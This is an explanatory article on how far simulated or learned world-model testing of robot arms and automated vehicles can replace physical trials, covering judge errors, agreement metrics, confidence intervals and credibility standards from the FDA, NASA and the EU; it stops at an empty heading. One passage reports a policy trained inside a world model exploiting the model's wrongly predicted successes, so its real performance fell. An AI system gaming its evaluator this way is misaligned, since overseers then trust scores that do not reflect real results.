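# How much real-world evidence a simulated or learned environment needs before it can replace real-world testing

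## What it means to test a system in a learned environment

Developers of robots and automated vehicles need to know how often a machine succeeds at its task and what happens when it fails. The most direct way to find out is to run the machine in the real world and record the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, some of them endanger people, and no one can repeat a trial exactly. So developers also test in simulation. For a long time they used physics-based simulators, which engineers program from physical laws and measured parameters. A newer alternative is the learned environment, which most researchers call a world model. It learns from recorded data to predict what a machine would observe after each action.

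The control program under test, called the policy, turns observations, typically camera images, into actions. If a policy stacks blocks in generated video, its score is evidence about the real robot only if the generated world behaves like the real one in the ways that matter. Researchers and safety authorities disagree about how much physical testing is needed to show that it does.

### The closed loop

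Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) follow a typical procedure in *RoboWorld*. They trained a video model on recordings of a robot arm and then ran eight existing policies inside it. Each run, or rollout, starts with real camera images from the opening of an episode that a physical robot performed. The policy receives these images with a written instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" and outputs an action. The video model takes the images and the action and generates the next views. This loop repeats for 30 seconds, and after the opening images the policy sees only generated views. At the end, a judge scores the video from 0 to 5 according to how much progress the robot made on the task. The judge here is a vision-language model, a general-purpose system that takes images and text and answers in text.

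Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, write the same loop in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, s_t, l), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{\le t}, l)$$

The policy $\pi$ picks action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$, the robot's own state $s_t$ (its joint positions, for instance) and the instruction $l$. The world model $M_\theta$ then predicts the next $H$ observations, marked with a hat, from everything up to that point. These predictions replace the observations on the next pass, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to every later step. In their experiments, a complete episode chains about 20 to 30 generated segments.

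Testing in a learned environment is closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy observes next. A replayed recording doesn't respond to the policy's actions. Wang Liang, a chief architect at the Chinese company Baidu, describes the problem in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). If updated driving software changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did, real drivers nearby would adjust, but the recorded ones keep to their old paths, so the scene stops making sense.

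### What else decides the verdict

When the judge marks a rollout as a failure, the fault may lie in the policy, the environment, the judge, or the choice of starting situations.

Errors in the learned environment can raise or lower a policy's score. Jeon and colleagues describe a policy that picks up the right object, which then vanishes from the generated video, so a pass-or-fail judge blames the policy for the failure. *ProWorld* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which the model hallucinates a successful interaction between robot and object and so inflates the success rate. To correct this, the developers generated failed interactions in a conventional high-fidelity simulator and added them to the training data.

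Automated judges make many errors even on real footage. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts touch, no judge scored above 0.60. The judges tended to pass ambiguous footage as success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, finds the same bias toward success in most studies that report the direction of judges' errors, and cites one judge that passed 61 of 101 failed runs.

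Not all judges lean the same way. *OSCAR* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 100 real clips, half of them successes. The judge agreed with the labels on 78 clips, recognising 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. If those error rates carried over to generated video, a policy that truly succeeds 80% of the time would score about 55%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would score about 21%. The better policy would still rank higher, but the gap would shrink from 60 points to 34. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts, which reduces random variation but not any bias that all five share. The scoring scale also matters. When Jeon and colleagues replaced their 0-to-5 scale with pass or fail, keeping the policies and the world model the same, the rank correlation with real-world results fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

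A policy's success rate depends on the starting situations it is tested in. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as an average over a distribution of environments, which vary in the objects, their positions, the lighting and the table. Suppose an arm always picks up a mug whose handle faces it and picks up other mugs half the time. Its success rate is 100% if all the handles face it, 75% if half do and 50% if none do. Each rate is correct for its own layout, but a rate measured in simulation is weak evidence about a kitchen where the mugs are placed differently.

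### Learned environments and physics-based simulators

Both kinds of environment leave a sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in reality. In a physics-based simulator, Badithela and colleagues trace the gap to mismatched lighting and textures and to inaccurate contact physics, including parameters such as friction. Engineers can reduce the gap, but doing so takes a lot of work. Ma and colleagues note that building a digital copy of every scene is laborious, and that cloth and other deformable objects are hard to simulate this way. A learned environment can start from a photograph instead of a digital copy, and it learns how cloth behaves from video.

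A learned environment gives engineers less to inspect. An engineer who doubts a physics-based simulator can look up its friction coefficient and measure the real table, but a video model contains no such number. Its predictions also become unreliable, or at least doubtful, outside the range of its training data. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) notes that recorded driving data contain only the actions the drivers chose, so the model's predictions are dependable for those actions, but a new policy may well choose others. *X-World* (2026), a technical report on the driving world model of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, breaks down the training data by the car's forward motion. Normal driving makes up 74.8%, standing still 21.0%, and everything else, including hard acceleration, the remaining 4.2%.

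### Verification, validation and accreditation

People who work with simulations have long used three terms to distinguish questions that are easy to confuse. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines them in its Instruction 5000.61. They are easiest to understand through a small task, such as a robot arm setting a mug on a shelf.

Verification means checking whether the environment matches its developer's own description. If the specification sets the mug's weight at 300 grams and requires a five-centimetre command to move the gripper five centimetres, verification confirms that the program implements both. The environment would still pass if real mugs weighed 400 grams.

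Validation means checking how accurately the environment represents the real world for its intended use, meaning the question the result should answer and the decision that depends on it. The tester runs the arm with real mugs and compares the results with the environment's. What counts as a good match depends on the question. An environment that poorly represents how a mug slips between the fingers can still be valid for testing whether the arm will hit the shelf, but useless for testing whether it will drop mugs.

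Accreditation is a responsible body's decision to certify that the environment is acceptable for a specific purpose. The body may refuse even when validation went well, for example because the mugs will hold boiling water near patients. DoD policy ties each accreditation to one intended use, so approval for choosing among prototypes does not carry over to a hospital ward.

### Ranking, estimating and releasing

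People put simulated results to three uses, and each asks more of the environment than the one before.

A developer with five versions of a policy may only want to know which to try on the hardware first. The simulated scores can then all be wrong, as long as their order is right. For example, an environment that adds 20 points to all five scores still ranks the versions correctly. Ma and colleagues mainly aim for correct ranking, which they measure by the correlation between simulated and real success rates. A ranking mistake usually wastes some hours in the laboratory.

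An estimate of a success rate must be accurate or have a known error. The OSCAR judge could rank a strong policy above a weak one and still report a 55% success rate for an arm that succeeds 80% of the time. A correct ranking doesn't reveal the size or direction of that error, and someone deciding whether the arm will pay for itself needs evidence of both.

Using the environment to decide whether to release a machine requires still more, because an average success rate doesn't show what the failures are like. Two robot arms may each succeed in 95% of trials, but one may fail by leaving the mug on the table and the other by throwing it. The environment has to reproduce the dangerous failures under the conditions the machine will meet in service, even though these failures may be rare and are the events least represented in recorded data.

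### Success rates and confidence intervals

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. If the mug arm succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the observed rate is 70%, but another 20 trials of the same policy would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

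If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85% for its true success rate. For a rival policy with 12 successes, the interval is about 39% to 78%. Twenty trials each are too few to tell which policy is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates that distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference.

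More trials narrow the range. With 140 successes in 200 trials, the range is about 63% to 76%. Simulated trials are easy to run, so a tester might run 10,000, see 7,000 successes, and report a 70% success rate with a margin of less than one point. That margin applies only to the success rate in simulation. If the real arm succeeds 55% of the time, the range excludes the real rate, and another 10,000 simulated trials would not correct the error.

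### Why the question is pressing

Robotics laboratories seldom run close to 356 trials. Badithela and colleagues say 20 to 40 per policy is usual. *PhAIL* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on real-robot tests from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none of the papers reported confidence intervals. A team at the Toyota Research Institute used 50 per task, policy and condition, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the team's warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

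Labour explains much of this. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 rollouts, or about 2.4 minutes each. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes 712 rollouts on a single task, which would require more than 28 hours at that pace. Jeon and colleagues produced 4,186 simulated rollouts with 100 hours of computing on graphics processors, without anyone resetting objects by hand.

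The quantities are larger in driving. The head of Baidu's world-model team told Gasgoo that each new version of the company's driving model covers over 700,000 kilometres of real road with a safety operator on board, without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. XPENG (2026) said on 29 April that its simulated testing covers the equivalent of 30 million kilometres a day, about 43 times Baidu's road distance, over more than 500,000 scenarios. That figure is for XPENG's simulation as a whole, and the company did not say in the statement how much of the distance was covered inside X-World. The results in the *X-World* report are example videos, with no comparison between simulated and on-road driving outcomes. Mileage on that scale removes nearly all sampling error but does not reduce errors in the environment. Other developers are moving the same way, including Waymo (2026),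 which has announced its own driving world model.

There are four main views on when such results can replace physical ones. The first is that they can once the environment's success rates, across several policies, agree with those measured on real machines. The second is that an environment is credible only for a stated use, and whoever relies on it must show that it is fit for that use, with more evidence the more harm a wrong answer could do. Badithela and colleagues represent a third view, in which every estimate still includes real trials, and simulation narrows the interval around it. The strictest view is that simulation can guide development and add to the evidence, but cannot replace physical tests before release.

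## The view that matching real success rates is enough

1X, which builds humanoid robots, says that one round of training a robot policy can produce dozens of saved versions, called checkpoints, and that fully testing one policy in varied homes takes days to weeks. A team therefore needs a faster way to narrow the checkpoints to a few. It could compare each checkpoint's actions with a human expert's, but 1X considers that an unreliable guide to how well the robot will work.

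Developers of world models propose running every checkpoint in the world model instead of on hardware, once success rates in the model have matched real ones. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, report such agreement for eight policies and say their early results point to "a practical substitute for hardware evaluation". They work at Runway, which develops video-generation models. They recommend a more modest procedure than that phrase suggests, which is to rank all the candidates in simulation and then test the best ones on hardware.

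### The case for measured agreement

A world model can make many mistakes and still be good enough for choosing between two policies, because it only has to rank them in the right order. According to 1X, a model that correctly predicts success or failure in 70% of attempts can pick the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time, if their real success rates differ by 15 points. Suppose the model gets 30% of successes and 30% of failures wrong. A policy with a real success rate of 50% then scores 50% in the model, and one with a real success rate of 65% scores 56%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the better policy still scores higher, and about 230 simulated runs of each policy are enough to identify the better one 90% of the time.

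This works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes for both policies. If it wrongly counts more of one policy's failures as successes, extra runs just make the wrong answer look more certain. Developers check for this by comparing simulated results with real ones.

Supporters of this view prefer comparing success rates to arguing about physics because a policy can behave differently even in a simulator with the right friction, if the lighting in its camera images looks wrong. Comparing success rates tests everything together, including the images, the contact between objects and the policy's reactions.

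Indirect signs of quality can also mislead. Ma and colleagues compared automatic video-quality scores for entries in a public competition with human ratings of how well each entry reproduced real attempts. A score for keeping the background steady had a correlation of −0.45 with the human ratings, because a video in which nothing moves does well on it. The score a vision-language model gave for realistic contact, force and friction had a correlation of −0.11, so picking the world model with the best physics score would not have helped.

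### Four measures of agreement

Suppose testers run $K$ policies both on a real robot and in a world model. Policy $i$ has a real success rate $s_i$ and a simulated success rate $\hat{s}_i$. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four measures below.

Pearson correlation shows how close the results come to a straight line when someone plots simulated rates against real ones:

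$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(\hat{s}_i-\bar{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i-\bar{\hat{s}})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over all the policies. An $r$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, however steep or high that line is. An $r$ of 0 means that there is no linear relationship, and −1 means that the points lie exactly on a falling line.

Spearman rank correlation uses the same formula but replaces each success rate with its rank. It equals 1 whenever the simulated order matches the real order.

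Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

$$v_{ij} = |s_i-s_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat{s}_i>\hat{s}_j)\neq(s_i>s_j)\big], \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\max_{j\neq i} v_{ij}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the tester finds the largest difference in real success rates among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these differences over all the policies. Swapping two almost equally good policies therefore adds very little to the average.

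The mean absolute gap is the average distance between simulated and real rates, ignoring the direction of the error:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i |\hat{s}_i-s_i|$$

The table shows how these measures can disagree. Two imaginary world models test the same four policies.

| | Real robot | World model 1 | World model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Policy B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Policy C | 60% | 70% | 70% |
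| Policy D | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute gap | | 15 points | 15 points |

World model 1's success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones because they rise by exactly 10 points for every 20-point rise in the real rate. It also has no rank violations. But its rates are wrong by 15 points on average, and it gives the weakest policy 50% when the real figure is 20%. A team can use it as it is to pick the best of the four policies, but would be badly misled if they used it to decide whether policy A is good enough for customers.

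The team could recover all four real rates by doubling each simulated rate and subtracting 80. But it knows this formula only because it has already measured the real rates, and it would have to assume that the formula also holds for the next policy.

World model 2 ranks policy A above policy B. Both correlations fall and MMRV rises, but the mean gap stays at 15 points, so the mean gap alone can't show whether the ranking is right.

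Pearson correlation also depends heavily on which policies the testers include. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 70, 71, 72 and 73%, and the world model predicts 73, 72, 71 and 70%. The correlation is −1, although no prediction is off by more than 3 points. Adding a fifth policy that succeeds 10% of the time in both places raises the correlation to 0.997, but the four good policies are still in reverse order, and the Spearman correlation is 0. MMRV is only 0.02, because the real success rates of those four differ by at most 3 points. One very weak policy can therefore produce a high Pearson correlation that doesn't help testers choose between the good ones. With only six or eight policies, any correlation is also a rough estimate.

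### Where the real results came from

MMRV comes from SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They recreated real robot set-ups in a physics-based simulator and used the physical robots as the reference. Studies of learned environments have adopted this kind of comparison, also with physical robots as the reference, but they differ in who ran the real trials and how closely the simulated test resembles those trials.

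#### Trials on the developers' own robots

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on 30 hours of a robot arm playing with objects. A vision-language model generated tasks from images of the table, an existing policy attempted them, and the system could run overnight without supervision. The recordings contained many missed grasps, slips and collisions, which are rare in human demonstrations.

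The team then tested 18 policies with 20 real and 50 simulated runs each, for a total of 360 real and 900 simulated runs. It had trained the policies on demonstrations that varied in quantity and quality, so that they would succeed at different rates and fail in different ways. Simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.877. This is lower than the other coefficients in this section, but the test covered more policies and included tasks with difficult contact, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel. Even a perfect world model would have a correlation below 1 in this test, because chance affects a success rate measured over only 20 real runs.

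Yin and colleagues also compared how policies failed, which is useful because success rates don't show this. For several representative policies, the predicted mix of failures broadly matched the real one.

1X also used its own robots as the reference. On one task, a robot picked up objects and dropped them into an opening for ten minutes at a time. The software chose at random which policy to run, and neither the operators nor the people comparing the results knew which it was. The company scored the real runs with this formula:

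$$\frac{\text{successes} - 3\times\text{resets} + 0.3\times\text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

A policy with 20 successes in 50 attempts and 4 resets would score 0.46, although its success rate is 40%. The world model predicts a success rate, so the two figures are on different scales, and comparing them can only show whether the same policy does better on both. The company says that a checkpoint with a much higher simulated score is likely to do better on the robot, though not necessarily by a similar margin. It gives no correlation coefficient. It also used the world model to choose between two image-processing components, and the one with the better simulated score did better in reality too.

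#### Results from a shared benchmark

Chen and colleagues took their real results from RoboArena, a benchmark that records how policies perform on physical robot arms. They generated 1,450 rollouts from the same starting conditions, with each policy reacting to the generated images. Simulated and real progress scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and an MMRV of 0.033. The simulation ranked the best and worst policies correctly but put some of the six in between in the wrong order.

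The paper concludes that the worst ranking error between any two policies is negligibly small. MMRV can't show that, because it averages the worst error for each policy. With eight policies, a single swapped pair whose real success rates differ by 0.13 would produce the same MMRV of 0.033. The paper also reports that the swapped policies performed similarly, which makes such a large error unlikely.

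They also compared their model with PolaRiS, which rebuilds a real scene from scans and needs someone to set up the objects by hand. On the policies that both had tested, their model reached a correlation of 0.986 and PolaRiS reached 0.98, and both ranked the policies correctly. The difference is too small to matter, but the learned model needed only starting images, which could save a lot of work for a team with hundreds of scenes.

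Tu and colleagues also used RoboArena, comparing six policies over the same 90 sessions for a total of 540 policy-session evaluations. Their world model, HF-WM, had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, a Spearman correlation of 0.956, an MMRV of 0.002 and a mean gap of 2.4 points. Its only ranking error was a simulated tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

These figures are excellent, but the test was easier than a closed-loop test. HF-WM predicted the video from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, apparently recorded in the matching real session. The policy didn't react to the generated images. If a real arm missed a cup and reached for it again, the recorded actions would include the second reach, a strong hint that the first one failed. A new policy has no such recording until someone runs it on a robot, so this procedure can't replace that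 run.

#### Published success rates

In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) started simulated runs of robot policies, including OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, from images of real robots. They report that simulated success rates correlated highly with real ones, and that the world model ranked different policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints in the right order.

For one group of 17 tasks, the real-world success rates came from results that Kim and colleagues had already published. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats this test with five newer world models and the same published rates. It calculates correlations across the 17 tasks for each policy and across all 51 policy-task combinations.

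A correlation over combinations of policy and task can be high even if the world model ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose that in real tests policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. A world model predicts 80% and 10% for A, and 90% and 20% for B. It ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, but the correlation over the four results is 0.96 because it correctly predicts much higher success rates on the easy task.

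#### Matching individual attempts

Ma and colleagues built WMBench, a benchmark that tests the world models themselves. It contains 2,989 recordings of real robot attempts on eight tasks, about half controlled by humans and half by a policy. A world model starts from the first image of an attempt it has not seen in training, a policy acts inside the model, and human annotators compare the outcome with the real one.

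Comparing individual attempts reveals opposite errors that cancel out in the overall success rate. If a world model predicts failure for ten attempts that succeeded in the real world and success for ten that failed, its success rate is exactly right, but 20 of its predictions are wrong.

The annotators give 3 for the right outcome in a convincing video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a stable video, and 0 for the wrong outcome in an unstable one. This scale combines outcome accuracy with video quality, which a tester would want to measure separately. A world model with an average score of 2 might get every outcome right in flawed videos, or it might get half of them wrong in good-looking ones. Better-looking video also raises the score directly, which helps explain why visual quality correlated strongly with the ratings, at 0.78.

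The team analysed 324,000 generated segments from the competition, enough for roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts, and used the findings to build GigaWorld-1. It says GigaWorld-1 improves on strong competing models by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement. That is a reason to prefer GigaWorld-1 to those models, but it doesn't show how far a simulated success rate will be from the real one.

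### Errors of the success judge

A judge's mistakes can narrow the gap between policies, as in the example of the OSCAR judge, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose the judge recognises a share $a$ of true successes and wrongly passes a share $b$ of failures. A policy with a true success rate of $p$ then receives the score

$$ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)p$$

If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, the score rises in a straight line with the real success rate. For example, if a perfect world model is paired with a judge that passes 90% of successes and 40% of failures, policies that really succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the time will score 50, 60, 70 and 80%, the same as World model 1 in the table. These scores correlate perfectly with the real success rates despite the judge's errors.

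Judges can also rank policies in the wrong order if one policy's failures are harder to recognise than another's. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails by placing a cup just outside its target, and the judge passes 40% of those failures. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and usually fails by never touching the cup, and the judge passes only 5% of those failures. If the judge passes 90% of successes for both, A scores 65% and B scores 56%, so the worse policy ranks higher even though the world model made no mistakes.

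Chen and colleagues had people score the videos. About ten graders watched each rollout, and the study collected more than 16,000 ratings. Averaging the ratings evens out differences between graders, but it doesn't remove errors in the video that every grader sees, such as an object sliding into the gripper by itself.

Most of the other studies used software to judge success. Tu and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each generated video showed a success. *WorldGym* used GPT-4o, and its released code gives the model only three frames of each rollout, from the beginning, middle and end. Three frames may be enough to show whether the carrot ended up on the plate, but they give little evidence of how it got there. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* uses the same frames but replaces the judge with Claude Opus 5.5 and asks for three verdicts per rollout instead of five. Any difference from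 the original results could therefore come from the new judge as well as the new world models.

1X uses the same network to generate the future video and to predict whether the attempt will succeed, and both outputs come from the same internal representation. If that representation contains a firm grip on a mug that the real robot would drop, the video and the success prediction will probably both be wrong. An independent evaluator might detect something odd in the video.

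Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to use their four-point scale and checked it against human annotators on more than 5,000 videos. It gave the same score as the annotators for 87.8% of the videos and came within one point for 99.2%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because confusing a 1 with a 2 on this scale means mistaking a wrong outcome for a right one, or the reverse.

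Simulated and real success rates can also agree because the errors of the world model and the judge cancel out. The world model might turn ten failures into successes while an overly strict judge marks ten other successes as failures. The total would be correct, but improving only the world model or only the judge would make the agreement worse.

### What the developers concede

Chen and colleagues say their study tests how policies rank, not their absolute success rates. They argue that ranking matters most for choosing a policy, and say they are still working on the rates. They also tested only one type of robot arm, working at a table. Quevedo and colleagues say their model reproduces the robot's movements well but realistic contact with objects remains difficult. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that PlayWorld still generates made-up events, that its errors can build up over long runs,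 and that they have not yet shown it works outside a controlled laboratory.

1X reports trouble with objects missing from the training data. Its model had little data on an air fryer, for example, so it treated the tray and the body as one piece and pulled the whole appliance off the counter. When the robot walks, small errors in the position of its lower body add up with each step.

Several developers found that their models predicted success too often. 1X found that when its model was trained without examples of failure, objects in the generated video moved into positions that made them easier to handle. Yin and colleagues found that false successes were the most common error in models trained on human-collected data. Tu and colleagues tested six existing models and found that they generally predicted failed attempts less accurately than successful ones. To correct this, they trained HF-WM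 on deliberately altered actions. Before that training, a cup could hang in the air after the gripper released it.

Optimism of this kind does little harm to a ranking if it affects all policies equally. If a world model turns 30% of every policy's failures into successes, a policy with a real success rate of 20% scores 44%, and one with a real rate of 80% scores 86%. The simulated scores rank the policies correctly and correlate perfectly with the real rates. But the better policy fails 20% of the time in reality and only 14% of the time in simulation, so anyone deciding whether it is safe enough to use would be relying on too low a failure rate.

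Simulated and real success rates can also diverge when developers use the world model to improve a policy. Yin and colleagues continued training policies inside two world models. Training inside PlayWorld improved real success rates by up to 65%, but training inside a model that had learned only from human demonstrations became unstable. The policy exploited cases where that model wrongly predicted success, and its real success rate fell. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model that ranks familiar checkpoints correctly may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors.

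Choosing the highest scorer from dozens of checkpoints carries a milder version of this risk, because the winner may rank first partly due to errors that raised its score. The damage is small if the team then tests the top few on a robot, as Chen and colleagues recommend. The team still relies on physical trials for the final decision, but the world model lets it skip them for the other checkpoints.

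## The view that credibility must be shown for a stated use, in proportion to risk

Comparing success rates can show that a world model ranks robot policies well. Engineers who certify medical devices, spacecraft and cars would accept that as evidence for ranking, but not for every use of the model, because they don't consider any simulator valid in general. In their view, anyone who relies on a simulator must state which decision the result will inform and show that the simulator is accurate enough for that decision. The more harm a wrong answer could do, the more evidence they require.

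### From a question to a judgement of adequacy

Medical engineers have worked out this procedure in detail. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a computational model of a medical device is credible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews devices before they go on sale, later based its guidance on V&V 40. Lenz (2022), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, quotes the FDA's complaint that manufacturers often submitted simulation results without a clear reason to trust the model for the use they made of it. According to Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, the FDA's 2021 draft set out nine steps. The final version followed in 2023.

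A hypothetical spinal implant illustrates the main steps. The manufacturer sells it in twelve sizes and wants to avoid breaking samples of all twelve in a testing machine. It plans to simulate every size, find the weakest, and physically test only that one.

The question of interest is what someone has to decide, in this case whether all twelve sizes can withstand years of walking and bending. The context of use is the model's role in answering that question. In this plan, the model picks the weakest size, and the testing machine shows whether that size is strong enough.

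Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence here is serious, because a broken implant could injure a patient. The influence is moderate, because physical tests follow, although those tests won't reveal the mistake if the model picks the wrong size. If the manufacturer relied on the simulation alone, the consequence would be the same, but the model's influence would rise and so would the model risk.

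The manufacturer then sets credibility goals for how thorough each kind of evidence has to be. These should be more demanding when the model risk is higher. V&V 40 lists 13 factors to consider, including software quality, the size of numerical errors and the accuracy of the inputs. For the comparison with physical tests, a modest goal might be to load one size of the device in one direction, while a demanding goal might cover several sizes and directions, with repeated samples and a stated uncertainty for both the simulated and the measured results.

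Two of the factors concern relevance, which is separate from accuracy. A model may predict almost exactly how a straight metal rod bends, but that is weak evidence that it will be accurate for a curved implant with screw holes. Robot developers face the same problem when they validate a world model on block stacking and then use it to test towel folding.

Finally, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence is adequate for the context of use. Under the FDA's framework, it does this for the planned evidence before collecting it, and again once it has the results. If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer can collect more, improve the model, or give the model less influence, for example by physically testing the three weakest sizes instead of one. A simulator with known errors can therefore still be useful in a role where those errors matter less.

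The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. It doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. A learned environment is a machine-learning model, so the developer of a surgical robot could not cite this guidance when seeking approval based on tests in generated video. The reasoning about influence and consequence still applies to such tests, but some of the 13 factors assume that engineers can check equations and measured parameters.

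### What NASA grades

NASA decided to write a standard for simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the resulting credibility scale. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), contains 43 requirements. Like V&V 40, it bases a simulation's criticality on the consequence of the decision and the simulation's influence on that decision.

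The 2024 revision splits the credibility assessment into two parts, one grading the simulation itself and the other the results of a particular use.

| Grades for the simulation | Grades for a particular set of results |
|---|---|
| Origin and quality of the development data | Suitability of the simulation for this use |
| Verification | Origin and quality of the inputs |
| Validation | Treatment of uncertainty |
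| Technical review of the development | Robustness of the results |
| Management of the development process | Technical review of the analysis |
| | Management of the analysis process |

A parachute simulation that engineers have compared with dozens of real drops might earn a high grade for validation. If an analyst then uses it for a landing site where nobody has measured the wind, the results would deserve a low grade for their inputs. A single grade would hide that difference. World models also need separate grades, because a model with an excellent record on one laboratory's table may receive starting images from an unfamiliar kitchen.

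Grades run from 0 to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, 0 means insufficient evidence. A 4 for validation means that all the simulation's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full range of operation. Few learned environments could meet that standard today. For instance, the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues covered success or progress scores for robot arms working at a table.

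NASA lets each programme define its own acceptance criteria instead of setting one grade that every simulation must reach. A designated technical authority within the agency approves the criteria. A programme can also adapt the 43 requirements if that authority formally agrees. The standard does guarantee that the person making the decision sees the weak grades along with the strong ones.

### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

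Before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle model in the European Union, a national authority must certify that the model meets the rules, a step called type approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that operate within a fixed area. One part of the regulation applies to any simulation model or virtual toolchain (a set of simulation programs) that a manufacturer uses to support its safety claims, so it can cover learned environments, unlike the FDA's guidance.

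The amount of scrutiny depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full credibility assessment, others need one only if the assessor decides so, and the rest need none. The exempt tools would presumably include a program that draws charts for a presentation, but not one that generates the camera images a car's braking depends on.

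For a full assessment, the manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook". It has to explain the assumptions behind the toolchain, where the data came from, and how the people who validate and use the toolchain were trained. The manufacturer also has to check for programming and numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. If the simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

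#### Comparing the toolchain with physical tests

The manufacturer chooses which quantities to compare with the real world. The regulation gives examples such as how often a sensor detects an object, the vehicle's position and speed over time, and when it begins to brake. The scenarios must cover as much of the simulation's intended range of use as possible. The manufacturer also sets the required level of agreement and must justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

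A manufacturer may validate separate parts of the toolchain, combinations of parts, or the whole. Checking parts separately can miss errors that appear only when the parts work together. For example, the front of a car dips when it brakes hard, which tilts its camera. A camera model and a brake model might each match reality and still give the wrong result together if neither accounts for the tilt.

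The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the result, and add safety margins to match. If the simulated stopping position could be wrong by a metre, the manufacturer can't treat a simulated gap of 20 centimetres as proof that the car will miss a pedestrian.

Under one clause, the assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain. Another requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of tests can prove this by itself, so the manufacturer would also need reasons to think that the untested scenarios resemble the tested ones.

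#### What the authority may repeat

The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents. It may also run physical tests of the complete toolchain, and may later audit the manufacturer in the same way. The regulation doesn't require these tests, so an authority could accept a toolchain after reading about the manufacturer's own comparisons. The amount of independent checking will depend on the authority's budget and expertise as well as on the risk.

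The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It added technical requirements for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers can eventually sell such vehicles without the limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year. It did not change the rules on simulation credibility.

### The United Nations rules

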